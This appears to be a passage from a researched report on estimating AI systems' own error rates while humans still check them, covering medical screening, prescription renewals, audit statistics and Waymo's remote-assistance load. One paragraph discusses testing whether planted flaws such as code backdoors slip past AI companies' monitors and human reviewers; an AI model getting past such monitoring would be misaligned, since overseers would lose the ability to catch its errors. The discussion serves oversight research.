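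In September 2020, YouTube told the Financial Times that it was bringing back more human moderators. The company may have expected the extra errors made without them to be temporary, but it evidently preferred to pay for human checks again.

The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Readers need to know how a platform calculated its error rate. Dividing reinstatements by removals in YouTube's 2020 data gives a rate of 1.4%, while dividing reinstatements by appeals gives 50%. A random audit would avoid this problem and could include videos that the software left up.

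### The MASAI breast-screening trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading. Unlike the YouTube and Tesla deployments, the trial had a comparison group. YouTube had no group of videos that people kept reviewing as before, and Tesla had no matched group of robotaxis when it began removing their safety monitors.

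Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for high-risk cases the software also marked suspicious areas.

| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
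|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, yet screening found 29% more cancers. The share of women called back for a false alarm was almost the same, at 1.5% compared with 1.4%.

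Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm, so the trial's main outcome was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Readers missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the screening. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, show 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group. The difference could easily be due to chance, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would count as no worse, and the whole range meets that standard.

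So people did much less of the reading without worsening the measured outcome. This is good evidence for the combination the trial tested, and I think the gain in detection is too large to be a fluke.

The trial doesn't show the AI's own error rate, however, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and radiologists made every decision to call a woman back. The trial also changed two things at once, removing most second readings and giving the remaining readers the AI's advice. The AI may have made up for the lost readings by marking cancers that a single reader would have missed, or by directing double reading to the women who most needed it.

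This evidence does not cover letting the software clear low-risk mammograms with no human reading. The result also may not hold at clinics elsewhere, since the trial used one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is trying to remove human checks in stages, whereas MASAI kept them fixed throughout. Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through an AI service called Doctronic. State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI to do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

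The rule has three phases. Doctors review the first 250 renewals before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 soon after. The AI then works without routine review of every case, although *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, says that doctors will still check a random sample of about 10%.

Published descriptions differ on what the 250 refers to. Healthesystems describes it as the first 250 patients in the whole programme, while *Who renews your prescription?* (Dinsmore and Nonalgorithmic, 2026) says it applies to each group of medicines. If 250 reviews were split equally among ten groups, each group would get 25, and an AI that was wrong in 5% of renewals for one group would have a 28% chance of showing no errors there. With 250 reviews for that group, it would almost certainly show several.

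At launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). But in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This means that in between six and seven of every 100 cases, the AI would have renewed a prescription that the doctor would not have.

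This comes close to an unassisted error rate for one kind of mistake, because the doctors judged the AI's recommendation before anyone had acted on it. The rate may be too high, since some disagreements could reflect a doctor's caution rather than an AI error. The state says it has each disagreement analysed for risk. The rate may also be too low, because the sample was small, the doctors worked for Doctronic, and automation bias could have led them to approve renewals they would have refused on their own. Utah has begun an independent review.

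Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic has since claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The 97% can't describe all the cases from the first five months, when agreement would have been at most 93.5% even if doctors had agreed with every decision not to renew. The AI may have improved, or the company may be counting something different.

The absence of adverse events is also weaker evidence of the AI's safety than it sounds. In phase one, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out, so the patients' safety reflects the doctors' work as well as the AI's. The sample is small too, since the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests between January and September. Even if 600 completed requests had caused no harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as one in 200.

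That completion count isn't an error rate, because the AI may have been right to pass many of the other requests to a doctor, and some patients may have given up or asked for a medicine the programme doesn't cover.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board objected that the pilot put patients at risk. It urged the state to suspend the programme in a letter dated 20 April 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that doctors were approving every renewal, and that the system had to demonstrate consistent safety before phase two could start.

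The reply addresses the concern about the first phase better than the concern about the last. If an AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that 250 reviews will include no such mistake, and a 29% chance that 1,250 reviews will include none. The random sample is an important safeguard, but it would take a long time to find an error that rare.

Another concern is missing information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require access to patients' health records. If the AI and the doctor both see only what the patient reports, and the patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, they could agree on an unsafe renewal, which would slightly raise their agreement rate.

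Utah's agreement with a second company, Legion Health, sets numerical conditions for relaxing review. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second. Fixed thresholds make it harder for a company or state under pressure to decide afterwards that the results were good enough. Doctronic's early 91% would fall well short, though it covers only recommended renewals.

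### Error rates and amounts of labour

The disclosures about Presto, Nate and Just Walk Out mostly showed how much work people did. Calculating the AI's unassisted error rate from such a figure also requires knowing how often the AI would have been wrong in the cases that people handled, and how often it was wrong in the rest.

In Presto's more advanced version, people enter 700 of every 1,000 orders. Suppose the software gets 98% of the other 300 right. If it would also have got 90% of the 700 right, its unassisted error rate is 7.6%. If it would have got only 20% of them right, the rate is 56.6%. The amount of labour is the same in both cases, so a restaurant can learn little from it about what would happen if the workers left. It matters a lot, however, to an investor who wants to know what each order costs and whether the company can grow without hiring.

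YouTube's reinstatements reveal only the errors that somebody appealed. MASAI measured how the delivered result changed with less human reading, which is what the people running a screening programme most need to know, but it did not establish the AI's own error rate. Utah's early results come closest to that rate, even though doctors were still checking everything, because the doctors recorded their verdicts on the AI's original recommendations.

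## Estimating the unassisted error rate while people still check

Like Utah, other deployers can estimate the AI's own error rate while people still check its work. Each method needs different records and depends on an assumption about unnoticed errors.

### Comparing the original with the final version

The cheapest method is to save the AI's original outputs and count how many the reviewers changed. If they changed 40 of 1,000, the estimate is 4%. This is right only if reviewers change every wrong output and leave every correct one alone. In the terms of the basic equation:

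**share of outputs changed = ed + (1 − e)f**

An AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, with reviewers who catch 40% of its errors and never spoil a correct output, also gives 4%. (The equation leaves out wrong outputs that reviewers replace with other wrong ones.)

Edits that don't correct a mistake raise the estimated error rate. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed AI-drafted notes from 30,000 medical visits. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the software's inputs didn't support, such as a laboratory result it never received. The doctor may be right to add the result, and a patient would reasonably call the draft incomplete, but the software made no mistake with the information it had. Editing habits also differ. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*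 (2026) identifies a small group of heavy editors who probably restructured their entire drafts.

Leaving out discarded drafts can make the estimate too low. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an AI drafted replies to 1,570 patient messages, and staff used only 132 of the drafts. An automated checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in those 132 and 0.69 in the rest. A clinic that saved only the drafts its staff used would therefore report less than half the average for all drafts, 0.65.

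The hardest problem to fix is anchoring, because a reviewer who has seen the AI's answer may come to agree with it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in *Just Put a Human in the Loop*. Groups of five people labelled the themes in 200 quotes from community conversations about Covid-19 in New York. In groups that did not see GPT-4's suggested labels, the majority chose 40% of them. In groups that saw the suggestions first, the majority chose 81% to 87%.

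Comparing GPT-4's suggestions with the reviewed labels would therefore indicate that fewer than a fifth were wrong, although people working independently would have rejected 60%. GPT-4's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the reviewed ones. The task was subjective, and the independent labellers often disagreed with each other, so some of those who followed GPT-4 may have produced better labels. The effect would probably be smaller on a task with clear answers.

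### Running the AI unseen

A *silent trial*, also known as shadow mode, avoids anchoring. The AI processes real cases as they arrive, but the people doing the work never see its answers. Afterwards, researchers compare the AI's answers with theirs.

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Doctors never saw the predictions, so errors could not affect a child's treatment. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on held-back images from the original data. In the silent trial, this fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, but most of the problem was the image format. The model had learned from JPEG files, and the clinic's new images were PNGs. Saving them as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85,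 and a retrained version scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

The result depends on treating the human answer as correct. Suppose an AI is wrong in 3% of yes-or-no cases and a person in 5%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 0.03 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.97, or 7.7%, of cases. Counting every disagreement as an AI error would give an error rate more than twice the AI's true rate, so somebody has to decide who was right, ideally without knowing which answer came from the AI. Reviewing disagreements still misses the cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake.

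For written work, two good answers may differ. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft* (2026) scores AI replies to patients against replies that clinicians wrote themselves, by counting the content a clinician would have to delete or add. This removes the AI draft's influence on what the clinician writes, but also penalises the AI for making a sensible point that the clinician left out.

Hospitals already use silent trials. One recent evaluation of chest X-ray software in the NHS, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid the software's findings from radiologists. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, reports that there is no formal guidance on running them.

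A silent trial also works only if the AI's answer doesn't change what happens next. In driving, the AI's choices would soon put the car somewhere other than where the human driver took it, which is why Waymo had to simulate what would have happened after a takeover. For tasks such as reading scans, a deployer could continue the trial after launch by hiding the AI's answer in a small random share of cases, though people would have to do those cases from scratch.

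### Planting errors

Another method is to measure the reviewers' catch rate with planted errors and use it to scale up the real corrections. Suppose that reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, and that they also correct 21 real errors in 1,000 cases. If they catch 70% of real errors too, then:

**real errors = 21 / 0.70 = 30**

The AI's estimated unassisted error rate is 3%, and nine errors reached users. Even if the method is sound, the counts are so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. Someone also has to confirm that the 21 corrections fixed real errors.

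The calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to spot. If reviewers catch only 35% of the real ones, the 21 corrections imply 60 real errors, 39 of which reached users. The company's records would be the same in either case.

Realistic errors are difficult to plant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so obvious that the AI systems caught nearly all of them. Litvak then made the errors harder to catch, partly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. The best system caught 71 of the 100. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. A company that planted only invented facts and wrong numbers would learn little about how often its reviewers notice that something is missing.

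One partial solution is to scale up each type of error separately. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found 67% of planted mistakes in formulas but only 54% of those in cross-references. As Litvak notes, if reviewers catch 10% of some type, one can multiply the number they find by ten to estimate the total. But if they catch none of a type, they also find none in the real cases, so scaling up can't show how many they missed.

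People have similar trouble noticing errors that cause no visible failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a silent defect. When they missed a silent defect, they were often highly confident. A test of only visible failures would therefore overstate how often people catch silent errors, which matter most.

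Planting errors also makes errors more common, which probably inflates the measured catch rate. If a company puts all 100 planted errors into the 1,000 cases, about 13% of cases contain an error instead of 3%. Spreading the planted errors over 10,000 cases would raise that share to only 4%, but the test would take ten times as long.

Regulators already require such tests in other fields. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, note that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows. They propose that AI companies report the share of planted flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. Nobody has published such a test of AI companies'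 human reviewers. Anthropic says it didn't extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues warn that the results would probably overstate how well reviewers perform, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

### Comparing two independent reviewers

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can also help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose two people check the same 1,000 outputs without consulting each other. Anna finds 40 errors, Ben finds 30, and 24 errors are on both lists. Ben therefore found 24 of Anna's 40, or 60%. If he also found 60% of all the errors, there are 30 / 0.60 = 50 in total. Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so they both missed four.

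This method, *capture–recapture*, comes from biologists who estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. The mathematician George Pólya applied the idea to misprints in *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976). If the reviewers find *a* and *b* errors with *c* in common, Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the formulas as:

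**total = ab / c**

**missed by both = (a − c)(b − c) / c**

The method needs no planted errors or known answers, but it assumes that Ben is as likely to find an error Anna found as one she missed. This assumption fails if some errors are hard for everyone to find. If the outputs contained the same 50 errors as before and another 30 that neither Anna nor Ben had the knowledge to recognise, Anna would still find 40 and Ben 30, with 24 in common, and the formula would still give 50. The true total would be 80, and the two reviewers would have missed 34 errors instead of four.

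These shared blind spots are common. All 12 EduPanel experts missed the same mistake about DNA replication, so comparing any two of them would not have revealed it. Two reviewers who both see the AI's answer may also anchor on it in the same way, even if they never talk to each other.

Other problems make the estimate too high. If Anna mostly checks figures and Ben mostly checks wording, they might share only 12 errors, and the formula would give 100. False alarms also raise the estimate because they seldom overlap. If each reviewer wrongly reports five correct outputs as errors, and none are the same, the estimate rises from 50 to about 66.

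More reviewers make it possible to model some of these patterns, but *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) explains that the estimated total always depends on an assumption the data can't test. Software engineers have used capture–recapture for decades to decide when to stop inspecting code. Yet *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) notes that few studies had compared its predictions with the actual number of remaining defects. Reviewers seem more likely to share blind spots than to divide their attention perfectly, so I would usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

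### Random audits with weighting

A random audit doesn't need an assumption about which errors people notice in ordinary work. Suppose that a routing signal flags 200 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers find 60 errors in them. Auditors then check 40 of the other 800, chosen at random, and find two:

| | Cases | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
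| Not flagged | 800 | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 62 | 100 |

Each audited case represents 20 unflagged ones, so the two errors found in the audit represent an estimated 40. Adding the 60 errors found among flagged cases gives 100 errors in 1,000 cases, an estimated unassisted error rate of 10%. Assuming that all unflagged cases are correct would give 6%. Dividing the 62 errors found by the 240 cases checked would give 26%, which is too high because flagged cases have more errors and make up most of the checked cases but only a fifth of the total.

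The audit also shows how well the routing signal works. The signal seems to have flagged 97% of errors (60 of 62) when only the checked cases are counted, but after weighting it flagged about 60% (60 of about 100).

Medical researchers call this mistake *verification bias*. Doctors often give a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose screening result was positive. They then see few of the cancers that screening missed, so the screening test looks more sensitive than it is. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that weights each group of patients by how many of its members had the definitive test. It works if the decision to test someone depended only on the screening result and other recorded facts.

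Most of a model's errors can be in the cases it doesn't flag. *Who Is the Regression About* (2026) describes audits of 650 LinkedIn records that an AI model had labelled. The auditors found 73 records where the model had missed a label and 14 where it had wrongly applied one. The estimated ratio of missed to wrongly applied labels is about 21 to one, much higher than in the raw counts, presumably because each audited record without the label represented many others.

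A small audit leaves a lot of uncertainty for the same reason. With two errors in 40 cases, the true error rate among the unflagged cases could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%, which puts the overall rate between about 6.5% and 19.5%. Finding 20 errors in 400 audited cases would give the same overall estimate of 10%, but narrow the range to about 8.5% to 12%.

Even with a large random sample, the measured error rate depends on what counts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes that three commercial AI note-takers had written about the same 142 consultations. AI models searched for possible errors, and other model runs decided which ones to accept. Under a strict instruction to reject anything defensible, 31% of the notes contained at least one error. The researchers then re-reviewed about a fifth of the notes using the same model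 and evidence but a more lenient instruction. The reviewer accepted 79% of the possible errors, up from 9%. Between 28% and 97% of the re-reviewed notes contained an error, depending on the standard.

A doctor who checked a sample upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors but also judged all nine sampled rejections to be genuine failures. The strict count is therefore probably too low, although the nine came from rejections that the models had rated important. Fox and colleagues also cite one company's study of its own product, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. Two audits can be compared only if the auditors used the same standard.

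### Outcomes that nobody can observe

An auditor can reread a medical note at any time, but some errors can be detected only from later outcomes, which human oversight may prevent. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the *selective-labels problem* in 2017. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

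Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 loans, staff block 100 of them, and 27 of the other 900 borrowers default. The AI was wrong in 2.7% of its recommendations if none of the blocked applicants would have defaulted, and in 12.7% if all of them would have. Auditing the blocked applications can't determine the actual rate, because those loans were never made.

Weighting can narrow the range if staff decided using only recorded facts. The lender can then use similar applicants who got a loan to estimate whether a blocked applicant would have repaid. But staff may have blocked someone because of a worrying phone call that never entered the file. When people may have used such unrecorded information, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible answers. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018)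 notes that if people always block a certain kind of case, the data contain no outcomes for similar cases.

The lender could approve a few of the blocked loans at random and see who repays. This would solve the problem at a modest cost, but a hospital can't measure the AI's error rate by giving patients drugs that a doctor has rejected.

### What a record without failures can show

When errors are very rare, an audit may find none. The *rule of three* gives the highest error rate that is still plausible. If each case fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

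**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

**p ≈ 3 / n**

An audit of 300 outputs without a single error therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to caution surgeons. Several published series of keyhole operations reported no major blood vessel injuries that led to death or loss of a limb, but the true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% or even 12%, depending on the series.

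If the checkers catch only a fraction *d* of failures, the limit rises to 3/(*dn*). At a 70% catch rate, those 300 clean outputs rule out only error rates above about 1.4%.

California's new rules require companies to test ordinary self-driving cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy them commercially, according to the California DMV. If a car had no failures in one phase, we could conclude from the rule of three only that it fails less often than about once per 16,700 miles. For heavy trucks, which need 500,000 miles per phase, the figure is about 167,000.

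Completing 50,000 miles without a crash is weak evidence that a car rarely crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, puts the rate for American drivers at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 526,000. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. While a safety driver is present, the absence of necessary takeovers would be better evidence about the software than the absence of crashes. Besides the mileage, California requires companies to submit a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

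Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would pass this test only about 22% of the time, and one exactly as safe would pass 5% of the time.

To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. Fleets have since grown, and Waymo reported driving four million miles a week in February 2026. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about 16 months and 8.8 billion would take about 42 years.

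### Estimates that go out of date

All of these methods measure the AI, the cases and the checkers as they were at the time. Driverless-car companies are likely to update their software several times in 16 months, and the miles driven with earlier versions count fully only if the new version is no worse. The rarer a failure is, the more data an estimate needs, and the more likely the system is to change before the data are complete.

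Users may not know that a model has changed. Litvak points out that several of the model names in the peer-review test are labels that the provider can switch to a newer version without notice, and that the two commercial tools gave no version at all. The three note-takers that Fox and colleagues audited gave no version either, so the researchers could identify their results only by date.

An estimate can also become outdated when the users change, even if the software doesn't. For example, an AI that is wrong in 2% of routine cases and 12% of complicated ones has an error rate of 3% if complicated cases are 10% of the total. If a hospital then opens the service to sicker patients and the share of complicated cases rises to 50%, the error rate becomes 7%. The hospital can predict this if it recorded error rates for each kind of case, but not if it kept only the average. READY's held-out cases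 couldn't have revealed such a change, because they came from the same benchmark as the cases used to set the thresholds.

For AI that produces text or reads images, a deployer can run a new version on saved cases with known answers before release. This quickly shows whether old abilities have got worse, but not how the AI handles new kinds of cases, so the deployer also needs a fresh random audit after any major change in the software or its users.

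### What a deployer should publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies take random samples of their AI-generated research work and report what kind of human review each output had, how far AI helped with the review, which defects people found, how severe they were and how long it took to find them. Most of this would be useful for any deployment. Together with the problems above, it suggests that a deployer should publish:

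- the version of the system, the dates of the measurement, and the kinds of users and cases it covers
- the share of cases that people reviewed, how the system selected them, and any other help it received
- the number of flagged and unflagged cases, how many of each the auditors checked, and how many errors they found
- the definition of an error, the instructions to the auditors, and whether they saw the AI's answer before judging the case
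- the unassisted and delivered error rates, each with a plausible range and broken down by severity
- the catch rate for planted errors of each type, how common those errors were, and the rate of wrongful correction

A company can withhold the planted errors, since reviewers who had read them could no longer be tested fairly. The raw counts are more important than the percentages. A reader who sees only "6%" can't tell that the deployer presumed 800 unflagged cases to be correct. If the reader also sees that auditors checked 40 of those cases and found two errors, they can work out that the rate is probably closer to 10%.

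## How the need for oversight changes as use grows

Companies rarely want to hire reviewers as fast as they add customers. The number of people that an AI system needs is:

**staff = cases per hour × interventions per case × hours per intervention ÷ share of time staff can be busy**

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases an hour, people intervene in 5% of them, each intervention takes six minutes, and staff can spend 80% of their time on interventions. The company needs 6.25 people (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8). At 10,000 cases an hour, it needs 62.5. To manage with the original staff, it would have to cut the intervention rate to 0.5% or the time per intervention to 36 seconds.

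The total number of errors that reach users also grows whenever use rises faster than the delivered error rate falls. If use rises tenfold while the rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, each case is five times less likely to go wrong, but the number of errors doubles. A passenger choosing a robotaxi should care about the rate, but a fire department should care about the total because any stalled car could block its engines.

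Growth can raise the intervention rate, because expanding companies usually take on unfamiliar cases. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 American cities and beyond. Staffing based on the rate measured in the first few cities may therefore be too low for the next ones.

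### Four million miles and 70 agents

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty in February 2026, while its cars drove four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour. If the cars requested help as often as Cruise's did in 2023, once every five miles, they would send about 4,760 requests an hour. Each agent would get about 68 requests an hour, or one every 53 seconds. Waymo's actual load could be far lower.

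Whether 53 seconds would be enough depends on what counts as a session. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that the cars resolved many sessions before a person looked and that people answered many others in seconds, according to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023). If sessions averaged 30 seconds, Waymo's agents would be busy 57% of the time. If sessions averaged 70 seconds, Waymo would need at least 93 agents working without a pause.

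Waymo's fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 vehicles by October 2026 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). At February's ratio of one agent to 43 vehicles, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty. Seventy agents could support a fleet that size only if each vehicle needed 85% less of their time than in February.

### When many cars need help at once

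Because requests arrive unevenly, staff can't be busy all the time. If requests come at random and a single agent is busy 90% of the time, standard queueing theory predicts an average wait of nine times the average handling time. In a pool of 70 equally busy agents, the average wait is only about 4% of the handling time, because somebody is usually about to finish. Large operators therefore need less spare capacity per car than small ones.

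This advantage disappears if many cars need help for the same reason. For example, 70 agents who each answer two requests a minute can handle 140 a minute. If requests suddenly rise to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait more than four minutes. If requests then fall to 100 a minute, clearing the backlog will take another 15 minutes.

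On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation in San Francisco cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

According to a filing by Waymo (2026) to California's Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to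 park or recall the cars.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96% of these stops. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

People had to retrieve the others. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 retrievals and reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also backlogged. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

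At Cruise's rate, Waymo's mileage would produce 800,000 requests a week. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had prompted a request, they would have added less than 1% to that number, so the problem would barely have changed an average.

Koopman told Fortune that the cause seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles had trouble. But the software's design also contributed, because it made the cars wait for an answer in places where a human driver would have kept moving. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for help arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than companies claim for robotaxis.

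Smith also suspects that poor management of the queue can make delays keep growing beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent first helps the car at the back of such a line, that car still can't move and may soon need help again.

Waymo said its confirmation rule dated from the early days of its service and was being adapted to a larger fleet. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals sets off an internal alert. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had also created a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but its representatives declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

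These changes should prevent a repeat of the same backlog, partly by letting cars cross more dark intersections without a human check. The added risk depends on how often agents used to tell a car not to go, which Waymo hasn't published. The changes may help less in other emergencies. If an earthquake brought down the mobile networks, cars couldn't get advice however many agents were on duty. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that the company could handle an earthquake.

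### The cost of keeping people vigilant

As an AI improves, its reviewers tend to miss a larger share of its errors even when they check carefully, and they may also have less reason to do so. In a 2025 paper summarised by Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this weaker incentive the *human-AI contracting paradox*. The rarer the AI's errors, the more an employer must pay to make careful checking worthwhile for the worker.

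*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a general version of the model. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. A worker who exerts effort *e* catches a share *q*(*e*) of its errors, at a personal cost *c*(*e*). The employer can't observe effort, so it pays *R* for each correct output.

Effort makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, so it raises the chance of payment by *p·q*(*e*). The worker's gain from making the effort is *Rp·q*(*e*) − *c*(*e*). This is greatest where a little more effort would add as much cost as pay, which gives:

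**R = c′(e) / (p · q′(e))**

For any chosen level of effort, only *p* changes as the AI improves, so the necessary pay rises in proportion to 1/*p*. For example, suppose that a careful check costs the worker the equivalent of $1 and catches 80% of errors. The worker will bother only if 0.8*pR* is at least $1:

| AI's error rate | Pay needed per correct output |
|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 |
| 1% | $125 |
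| 0.1% | $1,250 |

Almost all of this money would go on outputs that were already correct. Yin and colleagues prove that better-designed bonuses can't fully solve the problem if they depend only on accuracy, because the minimum payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. It may rise only in proportion to log(1/*p*) if the worker doesn't mind risk. At that rate, a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would multiply the minimum by 1.5 instead of 10.

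Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a fraction of the tasks and paying workers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of $25 makes the $1 check worthwhile, since 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1. The bonuses cost the employer an average of $1 a task, however rare the AI's real errors are. The scheme works only if workers can't recognise a planted error without doing the check. Yin and colleagues tested it on survey and protein data, but assumed that workers respond to pay as the model predicts.

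The model probably fits people paid for each item they label better than it fits doctors. In the model, the worst an employer can do is pay nothing, whereas a doctor who misses an error may lose a job or a licence. Such a penalty could motivate checking without a large payment for every correct answer, but it would also have to grow as errors became rarer. Many professionals also care about their patients or clients, although according to Knowledge at Wharton, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

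There is some direct evidence that people make less effort when an AI seems reliable. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that participants made less effort when the AI was confident. This can be a sensible way to save time, but it means that confident errors get the least scrutiny. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, so their reduced effort wasn't simply blind trust.

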